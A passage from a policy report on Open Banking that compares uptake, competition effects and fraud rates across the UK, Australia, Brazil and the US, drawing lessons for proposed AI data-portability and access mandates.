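Australia's Consumer Data Right has the broadest planned scope but the lowest recorded uptake. It is a general right to share data, which started with the four largest banks in July 2020 and expanded to energy companies in 2022. Non-bank lenders were due to begin sharing customer data in November 2026. The competition regulator accredits the companies that receive data, and full accreditation requires an independent security assessment that small companies find expensive.

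At the end of 2023, only 0.31% of Australian bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement, according to a review by the consultancy Accenture for the Australian Banking Association. The review put the industry's costs at about A$1.5 billion. The association represents the banks that bear those costs, so it had reason to stress the poor return. But the UK scheme had 3.9 million consumer users, or about 7% of adults, four years after its launch, and that gap is too wide for the association's bias to explain.

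Brazil's central bank runs the country's scheme, Open Finance, and made participation compulsory for the largest institutions. Customers have been able to share account data since August 2021, and the scheme also covers credit, investments and insurance. Institutions that receive data must also supply it. Payments run over Pix, the central bank's instant-payment system, which most Brazilian adults already used. Open Finance had about 62 million active consents in January 2025, or 39 for every 100 adults. This measure counts more than the UK's does, because it includes consents that nobody used that month, and one person can give several.

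Data sharing is widespread in the United States even though no mandate is in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million consumers had authorised a company to access their account data. Intermediaries called aggregators, of which Plaid is the best known, collect the data for thousands of apps. They began with screen scraping and have moved much of their traffic to APIs negotiated with banks.

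Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives Americans a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't finish the detailed rule for applying it until October 2024. The rule would have required the largest banks to start sharing data in April 2026 and forbidden them to charge for it. Banking groups sued immediately. Under new leadership in 2025, the CFPB asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the original rule in the meantime.

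The dispute over fees had become urgent that July, when JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told aggregators it would start charging them. JPMorgan argued that aggregators were building profitable businesses on systems the bank paid for, and that most of their requests came from automatic updates rather than customers using an app. Fintech companies replied that the data belongs to the customer, and that a bank could make competing apps unprofitable by setting the price.

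Section 1033 covers consumers and anyone acting as their agent or representative, and the legal question is whether aggregators qualify. Charging an aggregator that counts as a representative looks much like charging customers for their own records, but the case for free access is weaker if the aggregator is simply a commercial buyer. The CFPB reopened this question in August 2025, along with whether banks can charge fees. Without waiting for an answer, JPMorgan had by November 2025 signed paid agreements with the aggregators responsible for nearly all the requests it received.

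### Why uptake differs

| Scheme | What customers can do | Who enforces access | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Share data and pay | The CMA and FCA, with OBL monitoring the nine banks | 18.8 million connections, or 34 per 100 adults (June 2026) |
| Australia | Share data | The competition and privacy regulators | 0.31% of bank customers (end of 2023) |
| Brazil | Share data and pay | The central bank | 62 million consents, or 39 per 100 adults (January 2025) |
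| United States | Share data | Nobody, while the court's order of October 2025 applies | At least 100 million consumers (2023 estimate) |

Payments explain much of Open Banking's growth in the UK. HMRC, the tax authority, can offer Open Banking to people who already have to pay a tax bill, whereas a budgeting app has to persuade people to take up a new habit. Australia passed a law in 2024 that would allow companies to initiate payments and other actions, but the law did not itself enable any of them.

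Open Banking can be widely used without payments, though, since Americans share data on a huge scale and most of Brazil's consents are for data. In both countries, popular apps ask for the data when the customer wants something, such as a higher credit limit or a way to fund a new account. Moving a chatbot history also involves data but no payment. A portability right for chatbots could go as unused as Australia's unless a popular competitor built the transfer into its sign-up process.

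A common technical standard makes each new connection less work to build, because an app can reuse most of its code from one bank to the next. Murray and Buckenham report that UK adoption exceeds that of many comparable European markets. Those countries also had PSD2, so the UK's single standard and the body maintaining it are plausible reasons for the difference. However, Australia also has a single standard, and it did not lead to high adoption there.

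The effect of price is harder to isolate. Free access helps new companies start, and shops have adopted Open Banking payments partly because they can cost less than card payments. But a bank that earns nothing from a service has little reason to make it better than the law requires. Open Banking Expo's *Open Banking payments face reliability and data barriers, industry warns* (October 2026) reported on a discussion among Plaid, Barclays, HSBC and OBL about what still kept Open Banking payments from competing with cards. Fees in the US could give banks a reason to invest in better APIs, but the banks setting the fees also compete with many of the apps that have to pay them.

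Enforcement matters most when banks have no commercial reason to cooperate. Five of the nine UK banks missed the January 2018 deadline, and the CMA issued formal directions requiring them to finish. OBL still collects and publishes performance data for each bank brand, and an independent trustee can issue directions to a bank that falls short. Australia's regulator has also enforced its rules, and in 2025 National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties over missing or inaccurate credit-limit data. Such penalties can make a bank supply usable data, but its customers still need a reason to share it.

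## Did Open Banking make banking more competitive?

Open Banking has probably brought new companies into finance and helped some businesses find new lenders. It is much less certain that Open Banking weakened the large banks' dominance of current accounts and lending, which was the problem the CMA set out to solve. Most research is about the new companies rather than the established banks.

### Investment in new financial companies

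*Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj et al., 2025) covers the Open Banking policies of 168 countries. By October 2021, 80 governments had taken at least a first step toward Open Banking, and 49 had adopted their main policies. Among governments that had settled their rules, 88% required banks to share data, but only 34% extended the requirement beyond everyday accounts, credit cards and digital wallets. 18% required the companies that receive data to share their own in return.

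To find out whether these policies helped newcomers, Babina and colleagues used records of venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a stake. They looked at investment in fintechs, which use new technology to offer financial services. The estimate covers 2011 to 2021 and includes only 21 countries because the investment records for most others are too sparse.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in countries that adopted Open Banking with the change over the same years in countries that hadn't yet done so. Suppose fintech deals rise from 20 to 30 in a country that adopts it and from 20 to 24 in a neighbour that doesn't. Deals grew by 50% in the first country, but 20% growth would probably have happened anyway, so the method credits Open Banking with the remaining 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). The full equation is:

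$$\log(1+V_{it})=\beta\,OB_{it}+\gamma\log(1+N_{it})+\text{country}_i+\text{region-year}_{rt}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

V is fintech investment in country i and year t. OB equals 1 once the country has adopted its main Open Banking policy, and β is the effect of Open Banking. N is venture capital outside fintech, which accounts for general investment booms. The country term removes permanent differences between countries, the region-year term removes shocks that hit a whole region, and ε is what remains unexplained.

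In the April 2024 preprint, the estimated increase in the number of deals is about 36% (β = 0.308, standard error 0.125), with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 74%. The estimated increase in the amount invested is about 140% (β = 0.874, standard error 0.368), with a 95% range of roughly 16% to 390%. The median country had 19 fintech deals a year worth $89 million, so the estimates imply about 7 more deals and $125 million more investment a year.

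The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Investment in cryptocurrency and similar companies, which have little use for bank data, did not rise. In the January 2024 draft, Babina and colleagues also tested a false date five years before each policy passed and found no effect. But ten of the 21 countries are EU members that adopted the same directive, and the analysis weights EU members as a single country. The analysis therefore has only about a dozen independent cases, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the ranges above.

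Venture capital investment also jumped as soon as governments passed their policies, often before any customer could share data. It therefore reflects what investors expected from Open Banking rather than how many customers the new companies won.

Some of the numbers changed between versions of the paper. An April 2022 draft by Babina, Buchak and Gornall put the increase in fintech investment at 50%. Slides from March 2025 give larger effects for individual types of fintech than the 2024 drafts do, such as 0.72 instead of 0.66 for alternative lenders, probably because the equation on the slides leaves out investment in other industries. The slides also give the share of UK consumers who used Open Banking products in 2020 as about 15%, while the preprint gives 13%. The higher figure seems to double-count people who used two kinds of product.

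*The Effects of Open Banking on FinTech Firms' Dynamics and Funding Structure* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 payment fintechs in Spain with 373 other fintechs there between 2014 and 2022. After the EU's PSD2 directive took effect, the payment companies' return on assets rose by 24 percentage points relative to the others. They also raised equity more often and in larger amounts, and relied less on long-term bank debt.

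It is hard to tell how much of this came from access to bank data. Only nine of the 50 payment companies held one of the licences that PSD2 created for reading accounts or initiating payments. The rest included electronic wallets and payment gateways, which PSD2 affected partly through its new security rules. The period also included the pandemic, when a boom in online shopping would have helped payment companies more than, say, financial advisers.

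### New lenders for small businesses

The best evidence on competition between lenders comes from a policy related to Open Banking, the UK's Commercial Credit Data Sharing scheme. From 2017 it required nine large banks to share a business customer's account data with other lenders if the customer agreed. The scheme covered only businesses with annual sales below £25 million. A business with sales of £24 million is much like one with sales of £26 million, so comparing businesses on either side of the cutoff is almost like running an experiment.

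Babina and colleagues compared businesses with sales between £10 million and £40 million, on either side of the cutoff, before and after the scheme began. They counted a lender as new if the business hadn't borrowed from it in the previous three years. In an average year, 5.3% of businesses found a new lender. The scheme raised that by 1.36 percentage points, or about a quarter, in the simplest estimate, and by 1.53 points with the full set of controls.

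The same preprint uses a February 2020 survey of UK consumers. The table gives the main UK results, with approximate 95% ranges based on the standard errors.

| Group | Outcome | Difference, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses under the cutoff | Found any new lender that year | 1.53 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Businesses under the cutoff | Found a new lender that isn't a bank | 0.93 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
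| Businesses under the cutoff | Found a new bank lender | 0.61 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Consumers who shared data for credit | Had a credit card | 12.6 | 4.8 to 20.4 |
| Consumers who shared data for credit | Had a personal loan | 10.8 | 3.9 to 17.7 |

Most of the new business lending relationships were with non-bank lenders. The effect was confined to customers of the nine banks that had to share data, so the data sharing probably caused it. Interest costs fell for businesses that started borrowing from non-bank lenders. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* reports a 25% increase in new relationships with non-bank lenders, but in the preprint that figure refers to new lenders of any kind.

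The scheme gave more choice to businesses that could already borrow. Businesses with no lender were no more likely to find one after it began, while those with several lenders gained the most. A bank that sees healthy accounts has often already lent to the business, and the same accounts then attract other lenders.

The consumer results are weaker evidence. People who want to borrow are more likely to sign up for a service that checks their account for a lender, so borrowing may lead to data sharing rather than the reverse. Babina and colleagues partly address this by controlling for people's other credit products. They also find no difference in student loans or pawnbroking, where account data shouldn't matter. People who shared data for financial advice rated their own financial knowledge 0.37 points higher on a ten-point scale, but they may already have been more confident or more interested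 in money.

### Why sharing for advice and sharing for credit differ

Babina and colleagues built a model to estimate who gains and who loses overall. Each customer chooses between her own bank and outsiders, which may be fintechs or other banks. Her benefit from company j's product is:

$$u_{ij}=-\alpha p_{ij}+(\theta+\lambda)R_{ij}+\lambda(1-R_{ij})S_i+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here p is the price and α is how much she minds paying it. R equals 1 if the company is her own bank, and θ is the convenience of keeping everything there. λ is the value to her of a tailored product. Her own bank can always tailor its product because it has her data, but an outsider can only if she shares that data, in which case S equals 1. ε is her taste for that company.

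New companies enter until the next one would not recover its fixed startup cost. Customers differ in how much they dislike sharing data, and each shares only if the better offers outweigh her dislike.

In the version of the model where data is used for advice, everyone gains. Sharing can only improve the offers a customer gets, because a budgeting app with access to all her spending gives better suggestions and nothing in the data makes her more expensive to advise. Outsiders' products improve, more outsiders enter the market, and the extra competition benefits even customers who keep their data private.

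When customers share their data to get credit, it also shows how much they will cost the lender. Lenders offer lower rates to people whose accounts look safe. People whose accounts look risky keep them private, and lenders start to treat not sharing as a sign of risk. In the model, about 60% of the safest borrowers share their data, and almost none of the medium-risk or high-risk borrowers do. Outside lenders then charge people who don't share slightly more than before.

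Those borrowers are still better off in the main version of the model, because sharing brings in more lenders and they gain more from the extra choice than they lose from the higher rate. The result depends on how much people value privacy. If many safe borrowers keep their data private on principle, lenders can infer little about risk from a refusal to share. Once the dislike of sharing falls below about 85% of its estimated UK level, some high-risk borrowers are worse off than they were without Open Banking.

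A margin of 15% is small for a model that depends on so many inputs and assumptions. Babina and colleagues combined UK attitudes to privacy with figures from part of the US mortgage market, and set the amount of entry to match their estimate from venture capital, which has a very wide range. They also assume that each additional lender gives customers another product they might like, which builds in some benefit from entry. The contrast between advice and credit is more dependable than the finding that everybody gains, because it depends on what customers' data reveals rather than on the exact numbers.

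A right to move chatbot histories would be closer to the advice case if companies used the histories to improve their answers, and closer to the credit case if they used them to decide whom to serve or how much to charge.

### How everyone can lose from voluntary sharing

An example shows how lenders can come to treat a borrower's refusal to share data as a bad sign. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow £1,000 for a year. Eighty are good borrowers who always repay. The other 20 are bad borrowers who each have an 80% chance of repaying and otherwise pay nothing. Lenders can raise money for free, and competition keeps their profits at zero.

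Without data, lenders can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. On average 96% of loans are repaid, so lenders break even by charging everyone 4.2% interest (1 ÷ 0.96 = 1.042). Suppose borrowers can share their account data, which shows exactly who is good. Bad borrowers never share, and some good borrowers don't either because they value their privacy.

| Good borrowers who share | Rate for people who share | People who don't share | Rate for people who don't share |
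|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 good, 20 bad | 4.2% |
| 20 | 0% | 60 good, 20 bad | 5.3% |
| 60 | 0% | 20 good, 20 bad | 11.1% |
| 75 | 0% | 5 good, 20 bad | 19.0% |
| 80 | 0% | 20 bad | 25.0% |

A good borrower who keeps her data private is as safe in the fourth row as in the first, but her rate has risen from 4.2% to 19%. Nobody has forced her to share her data, but lenders now see her decision not to as a sign of risk because other borrowers have shared theirs.

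In this example, the borrowers who share their data do well because lenders compete for them. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows what can happen when lenders don't compete. In its model, a traditional bank knows more about its customers, while a rival fintech is better at analysing data. Before Open Banking, the fintech has to worry that the borrowers who accept its offers are the ones the bank turned down. This problem, known as the winner's curse, makes the fintech cautious, so the bank can charge more.

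Sharing the bank's data reduces the fintech's disadvantage. If the two lenders become about equally good at judging borrowers, competition improves. But a fintech with both the bank's data and better algorithms may become much better at it than the bank. The bank then becomes cautious in turn, for fear of the winner's curse, and the fintech gains the market power the bank had.

In a variant of the example, 60 good borrowers share their data, but only one fintech can use it. The other lenders can't see who has shared, but they know that the 40 people left are half good and half bad, so they charge 11.1%. The fintech can then charge its 60 customers 10%, which they accept because the alternative is 11.1%. All 100 borrowers now pay more than the original 4.2%, and the fintech earns £6,000.

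The good borrowers would be better off if they all refused to share, but no borrower can bring back the old rate by refusing alone. He, Huang and Zhou (2020) made the same point in an earlier version, where the financial industry as a whole can gain while every borrower loses. The example is simpler than their model, in which the bank starts with an information advantage that borrowers already pay for.

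The outcome He and colleagues describe could happen, but only if one lender pulls far ahead of the rest. If many fintechs can use the data, or the banks improve their own technology, safe borrowers gain and risky ones pay more or can't borrow. The number of companies able to use shared data therefore matters as much as the right to receive it. The same problem could arise if an AI mandate released a dataset that only one or two rivals had the computing power to use.

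Evidence from Germany suggests that loan applicants who refuse to share their bank data face a moderate penalty. Nam (2022), in *Open banking and customer data sharing*, studied applications to the country's largest fintech lender, which let applicants choose whether to share that data. According to the Philadelphia Fed's account, people who shared were 40% more likely to get a loan than comparable people who didn't, and they paid lower rates. Many looked fairly risky by traditional measures and used their account data to show they were safer than their credit scores implied. Applicants with the worst scores gained less.

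Nam also divided applicants into groups by characteristics such as age, gender and income. In groups where a large proportion shared their data, people who refused were less likely to get a loan. The effect was limited, probably because the lender knew that many people refuse to protect their privacy. Women and older applicants shared less often, so they would bear more of the penalty if sharing became normal.

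Nam concludes that Open Banking improves access to finance, while the UK business scheme did nothing for companies without a lender. The two findings are compatible because Nam's applicants had come to a lender that specialises in analysing this kind of data, and a person with a poor credit score may still have a healthy bank account. But Nam studied only one lender, so the results can't show whether borrowers across Germany gained or whether this lender took the best of them from its competitors.

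### Higher prices elsewhere in the bank

Banks can also respond to competition in one market by charging more in another. *Open Banking with Interdependent Payment and Credit Markets* (Akoguz, Roukny and Vadasz, 2023) models two banks that sell payment services to businesses and then lend to them. The payments generate data that a bank can use to monitor borrowers and make sure they put effort into their projects.

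Without Open Banking, each bank can monitor only its own payment customers. Those customers may later take out profitable loans, so the bank has a reason to keep payment prices low to win them. With Open Banking, both banks can see a customer's payment data, so they compete harder on loans and earn less from them. Payment customers are then worth less to the banks, which charge more for payments. Businesses that need monitoring are also willing to pay more, since using a bank for payments now gets them better loan offers.

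The businesses that lose are at the two extremes of wealth. In the model, a business can borrow without monitoring only if its own money covers at least this share of the project's cost:

$$\bar K=\frac{\rho_H b_0}{\rho_H-\rho_L}-(\rho_H R-1)$$

Suppose the project costs 1 and pays R = 1.5 if it succeeds. The chance of success is ρ<sub>H</sub> = 80% if the owner works hard and ρ<sub>L</sub> = 40% if she doesn't, and her personal gain from slacking is b<sub>0</sub> = 0.3. The threshold is then 0.4, so she has to put in 40% of the cost herself. If monitoring halves her gain from slacking and costs the bank 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.15.

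A business that can put in 25% needs monitoring to get a loan, so it benefits when two banks compete to lend to it. A business that can put in 60% could already borrow cheaply, and one with 5% can't borrow in either case. Both of these businesses pay more for payment services and get nothing in return. The model still predicts that more good projects get funding overall, but total gains for businesses and banks depend on how many businesses are in each group.

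This theoretical result depends on banks keeping market power over payments. Open Banking may also weaken that power, since fintechs can now start payments from a customer's account. But the model shows why falling loan rates alone would be poor evidence that customers are better off. Athey and Scott Morton's AI monopolist behaves similarly when a regulator caps only one of its two fees.

### Entry without deconcentration

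A mandate can lead new companies to start competing (entry) without reducing the largest companies' combined share of the market (deconcentration).

In a hypothetical market where four large banks have shares of 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and 30 small banks have 1% each, the HHI is 1,380. If 50 fintechs replace five of the small banks and split their 5% equally, the number of competitors more than doubles, but the HHI falls only to about 1,376 and the four large banks still have 70% of the market. If instead no company enters but one small bank takes five percentage points from the largest bank, the HHI falls to 1,190.

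Newcomers such as xAI and DeepSeek have already entered the AI market and built strong models, but the three leaders' share of business spending has still grown.

Much use of Open Banking in the UK also leaves the large banks' market shares unchanged. A Lloyds customer who pays a tax bill through Open Banking keeps her current account there, and the payment company has mainly taken business from the card networks. A budgeting app that displays a Barclays balance doesn't move the money out of Barclays. Large banks can use the system too, by asking customers to share data from their accounts with rivals.

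Loans are different, because a business that borrows from a new lender may borrow less from its old one. The UK business scheme is therefore the closest thing to evidence that concentration fell. But an extra 1.5 businesses in every 100 finding a new lender each year would shift the market slowly, and some of them will have added a lender without leaving their bank. In Babina and colleagues' model, customers' own banks lose business to outsiders, but those outsiders include other large banks, so the result could also arise from large banks exchanging customers.

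The direct test would be to compare the large UK banks' shares of current accounts and lending before 2017 with their shares today. None of these studies makes that comparison. Babina and colleagues measure investment and new lending relationships, and Alonso-Robisco and colleagues leave banks out of their analysis. This research therefore neither directly supports nor disproves the claim that Open Banking made UK banking less concentrated.

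A fall in the large banks' market share wouldn't necessarily be due to Open Banking, because a bank like Monzo can also attract customers with a better app, without using another bank's data. The size of the fall can also depend on whether share is measured by accounts or by deposits. Someone who opens a Monzo account for holiday spending but keeps her salary at Barclays reduces Barclays' share of accounts but barely affects its share of deposits.

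Open Banking's effect on market shares is particularly hard to isolate because of how the UK introduced it. Researchers could have compared the nine banks under the CMA's order with the rest if PSD2 hadn't applied to the rest from the same day. The business lending scheme is easier to evaluate only because it had a cutoff at £25 million. To find out whether an AI access mandate worked, a government could record market shares before it began and give some companies access later than others.

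## Did Open Banking lead to more fraud or data breaches?

In 2025, fraudsters took a larger share of the money sent through Open Banking than of the money sent by ordinary UK bank transfer, and a much larger share of online card spending than of either. These comparisons don't show that Open Banking increased fraud overall, since many of the criminals could have used another payment method instead. There is much less evidence on stolen data than on stolen money.

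### How access can go wrong

The UK scheme has a control for each of the main dangers, but every control leaves a gap.

| What goes wrong | Main control | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal poses as a data company | FCA authorisation, and the certificate that the bank checks | An authorised company or its agent behaves dishonestly |
| Hackers break into a company that holds customers' data | FCA security checks, and permissions that limit what the company receives | The hackers keep whatever they copied |
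| A fraudster tricks a customer into sharing data | A login at her own bank, where she reviews the request | She believes the fraudster's explanation and approves it |
| A bank's API has a fault and returns the wrong person's data | A common standard, testing and monitoring | A new fault goes unnoticed for a while |
| A fraudster gets a customer to make a payment under false pretences | The bank's fraud checks, including whether the payee's name matches the account | The fraudster uses an account in the name of a recruited "money mule" |

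Banks divide payment fraud into two types. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into approving the payment. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal gets into the victim's account and makes the payment himself, perhaps with a stolen phone or by persuading her mobile company to move her number to his SIM card. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) reports that authorised fraud made up more than two-thirds of Open Banking fraud in early 2026.

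They describe a recent scam that gets past most of the controls. The victim receives a text, apparently from her bank or a well-known shop, offering to refund a suspicious purchase. A link takes her to a fake website, which asks her to connect her bank account through a third-party provider. She thinks she is agreeing to receive money, but she is approving a payment to the fraudster. She can lose the money even when the provider is properly authorised and the bank's login works correctly.

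Banks could catch more of these payments if they knew what each one was for. Open Banking Limited (OBL) has tested "transaction risk indicators", which show the bank what a payment is for and whether the company starting it has a contract with the merchant. In the pilot, the indicators appeared to help banks spot fraud and block fewer genuine payments, but they aren't compulsory in most cases.

### Fraud rates compared with ordinary bank transfers

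OBL's fraud figures come from banks that handle more than 60% of Open Banking payments and supply the data voluntarily. In 2025, fraud accounted for 0.017% of Open Banking payments, or about 1 in 6,000, and 0.035% of their total value.

Delesalle and Davey, who both work for OBL, compare these rates with an industry average of 0.043% by number and 0.026% by value. But about 85% of the fraudulent payments in that average are online card purchases, so it is little help in judging whether Open Banking is riskier than an ordinary bank transfer, which uses the same payment system.

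A closer comparison is fraud as a share of all bank transfers. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts 486,050 scam payments through Faster Payments in 2025, worth £460.9 million. It also counts 37,646 cases, worth £104.4 million, in which criminals got into accounts by internet, phone or app. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, recorded 4.74 billion single immediate payments worth £3,446 billion in its *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). Dividing the fraud by those totals gives the second row of the table.

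| Payments | Fraud by number | Fraud by value | Average fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Open Banking, 2025 | 0.017% | 0.035% | £785 |
| UK bank transfers, 2025 | 0.011% | 0.016% | About £1,080 |
| UK bank transfers and online card purchases, 2025 | 0.043% | 0.026% | £266 |

On this basis, Open Banking's fraud rate was about 1.5 times that of bank transfers by number and 2.1 times by value. The comparison is rough. Some institutions don't report fraud to UK Finance, while Pay.UK counts everyone's payments, so the true rate for bank transfers is probably higher. UK Finance also counts account break-ins as cases, and one case can involve several payments. Still, the gap by value would disappear only if UK Finance's figures missed more than half of all bank-transfer fraud.

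The mix of customers may explain part of the gap. Consumers make almost all Open Banking payments, and in early 2026 their fraud rate by number of payments was eight times that of businesses. Faster Payments also carries many large business payments, which lower its overall rate.

Payment size is a less convincing explanation. Delesalle and Davey suggest that the fraud rate by value is high because people use Open Banking for larger payments, such as investments. Open Banking payments may be larger than card payments, but their figures imply an average of about £380, roughly half the £727 average for Faster Payments.

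Most of the gap opened in the second half of 2025. Data in *Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys* (Delesalle and Davey, 2025) give fraud rates by value for the first half of that year of 0.020% for Open Banking, about 0.017% for bank transfers and about 0.14% for online card purchases. By the first quarter of 2026, Open Banking's rate had risen to 0.040%. (The 2026 report prints this as 0.40% in one place, but its breakdown by type of fraud adds up to 0.040%.) Open Banking's fraud rate by number of payments doubled in a year, from 0.012% to 0.024%, but it had been 0.023% in the spring of 2024, so the rise may be partly a return to earlier levels.

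If the 2025 rates apply to all 351 million Open Banking payments that year, about 60,000 were fraudulent and victims sent about £47 million. That is around 8% of the losses from bank-transfer fraud. Without Open Banking, some of those criminals would have asked victims for an ordinary transfer instead. Most of the banks that spoke to OBL in 2025 saw little difference between fraud through Open Banking and fraud through other channels, which suggests much of it would have happened anyway. The fake refund scam is more likely to be fraud that Open Banking added, because it exploits customers' unfamiliarity with a new way to pay.

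EU figures are less useful for isolating the effect of Open Banking. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud at 0.002% of credit transfers by number and 0.001% by value in 2024. These figures cover all credit transfers, however the customer started them, including very large business payments.

PSD2 also introduced stronger login checks at about the same time as third-party access, so either could have caused a change in overall fraud. The checks seem to reduce card fraud. The card fraud rate is about 17 times higher on payments to countries outside the European Economic Area, which may not require the checks, than on payments within it. The checks do less to stop criminals who persuade customers to pay them. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

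### Data breaches

OBL's fraud reports cover payments, so they don't show whether a budgeting app has lost its users' transaction histories. Companies that handle financial data have had breaches elsewhere. In July 2020 Dave, a US app that reads customers' bank accounts to warn them about overdrafts, disclosed that hackers had stolen records of about 7.5 million users. They got in through Waydev, a former software supplier. The records included names, birth dates, addresses and encrypted Social Security numbers, but Dave said they didn't include bank account numbers or transactions.

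A company can also expose data without being hacked. In May 2021 a configuration error at Klarna, the Swedish payments company that owns Sofort, showed some app users other people's information for about half an hour. Klarna estimated that the error affected up to 9,500 people.

Both companies exposed data from their own systems, and neither incident involved the UK scheme's bank APIs. A secure connection to the bank doesn't protect data held in a company's own systems. To protect that data, the UK relies on the FCA's assessment of each company's security, which can't cover every supplier or software update.

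Establishing whether the UK scheme has avoided a large breach is harder than measuring its fraud rate. A company must report a serious breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Criminals can use stolen data months or years later, as UK Finance notes, and by then the source may be impossible to trace.

The nine banks had handled more than 100 billion API calls by July 2026, according to bobsguide's *UK Open Banking Hits 100B API Calls and 1B Payments Milestone* (2026). At that scale, a flaw that let any company read any customer's account would probably have been discovered by now. But even a record with no breaches would be weak evidence about the risk of rare, large ones, because a scheme that suffers a large breach once every 20 years on average has about a 64% chance of getting through its first nine years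 without one.

### Screen scraping as the alternative

Without a mandate, many people would still share their bank data through screen scraping, in which an app logs in with the customer's password. The bank may be unable to tell the app from the customer, or from a thief with the same password. To stop one app, the customer has to change her password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it.

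Someone who steals a screen-scraping company's stored passwords can try to log in to all its customers' accounts. An Open Banking token is less useful to a thief because its permissions are limited and the bank can cancel it without the customer changing her password. Open Banking also avoids teaching customers to type their bank passwords into other companies' websites, a habit that phishing sites exploit.

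Screen scraping has caused disputes even without a theft. In 2022 a US court approved a $58 million settlement of claims against the aggregator Plaid. Customers alleged that Plaid had used login screens that looked like their banks' and collected more data than it needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

Open Banking therefore very likely makes each connection safer, but a mandate can also increase the number of connections. If a mandate cut the risk per connection by 80% but led to ten times as many connections, the expected number of people harmed would double. In the United States, where data sharing is already widespread, a secure mandatory system would mostly replace existing connections. In the UK, much of the activity is new. The number of Open Banking payments grew more than a thousandfold between 2018 and 2025, so few of them can have replaced payments made by screen scraping.

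### Who bears the losses

A UK bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if a third-party company started the payment. The bank can then recover the money from that company if the company was at fault. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the right to a refund. In practice, banks refund almost all unauthorised losses, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*.

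Victims of authorised fraud had weaker protection until October 2024, when the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, as Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* explains. A company that only starts the payment therefore has less to lose from a scam than either of those firms.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer wasn't careful enough, but this is rare. Firms rejected about 1,700 claims on those grounds in the first quarter of 2026, or 2% of the total, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

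Victims recovered 89% of covered losses in the rules' first 15 months, Neopay reports, but only 61% of all losses from authorised fraud in 2025. The rules exclude payments to accounts abroad, where losses rose by 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million. They also exclude larger businesses and claims made more than 13 months after the payment.

Fake refund scams also make it harder to decide who pays. The victim approved something without knowing it was a payment, and banks told OBL that they struggle to classify such cases as authorised or unauthorised. The classification can determine which refund rules apply.

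Open Banking does not guarantee this protection. In the EU, which introduced similar access rights, customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries may be treating any payment that passed the login checks as authorised, which leaves the victim to bear the loss.

### Why bank fraud is a limited guide to AI risks

Because money is replaceable, a refund restores the victim's balance, although the banks bear the cost and the criminal may keep the proceeds. Banks can also freeze the receiving account if they act quickly. The average fraudulent payment is £785, which is small enough for banks to cover the losses and adjust their controls as new scams appear.

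Stolen information is much harder to put right than stolen money. A transaction history can reveal a person's illness, religion or gambling habit, and cancelling an access token doesn't erase copies already made. A promise to delete data is also difficult to check, as Facebook found with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Chatbot conversations can be at least as revealing as bank statements, so portability for chatbots would carry the privacy risk of Open Banking, but refunds could not make up for most of the losses.

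API access to an AI model is more like Open Banking because the provider can revoke it. But the provider can't take back instructions the model has already given or repair the harm they caused.

The fraud losses recorded under Open Banking are frequent and small. They can help a regulator estimate how many customers might fall for a fake chatbot-transfer request, but not how likely someone is to use a released model to make a pathogen. Banks could let some fraud through, measure it and tighten their checks the following month, but a government that forced the release of a dangerous model couldn't correct its mistake that way.

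## What happened when other industries were forced to share?

Open Banking mostly provides evidence about the portability of customers' data. Governments have also required companies to let rivals use their networks or technology, which is closer to requiring AI companies to share access to their APIs or model weights. Researchers have measured how some of the older mandates affected prices, entry and investment.

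### Telephone numbers

Number portability lets customers keep their phone numbers when they change companies. Without it, a customer who leaves has to give everyone she knows a new number, so her current company can charge her more without losing her.

Letting customers keep their phone numbers when they switch carriers can in theory raise or lower prices, as *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Ferreira and Telang, 2016) points out. Portability makes it harder to overcharge existing customers, but it also weakens a company's reason to attract new ones with low prices now in the expectation of overcharging them later.

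Mobile plan prices fell in the United States after it introduced number portability in November 2003. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) examined plans from January 2003 to June 2004 and found that list prices fell 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Larger carriers, which had more captive customers to lose, made deeper cuts. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of market share implied a further cut of 6.4%.

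All the major US markets got portability at the same time, so there was no market without it for comparison, and part of the price drop might have happened anyway. But prices fell more on larger plans, which makes portability a more convincing explanation. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* reports that average prices fell by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for medium-sized plans and $8 for the largest. Larger plans cost more to begin with, but that probably can't explain a sixteenfold difference. *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, which studies toll-free numbers, also finds larger price drops on larger contracts.

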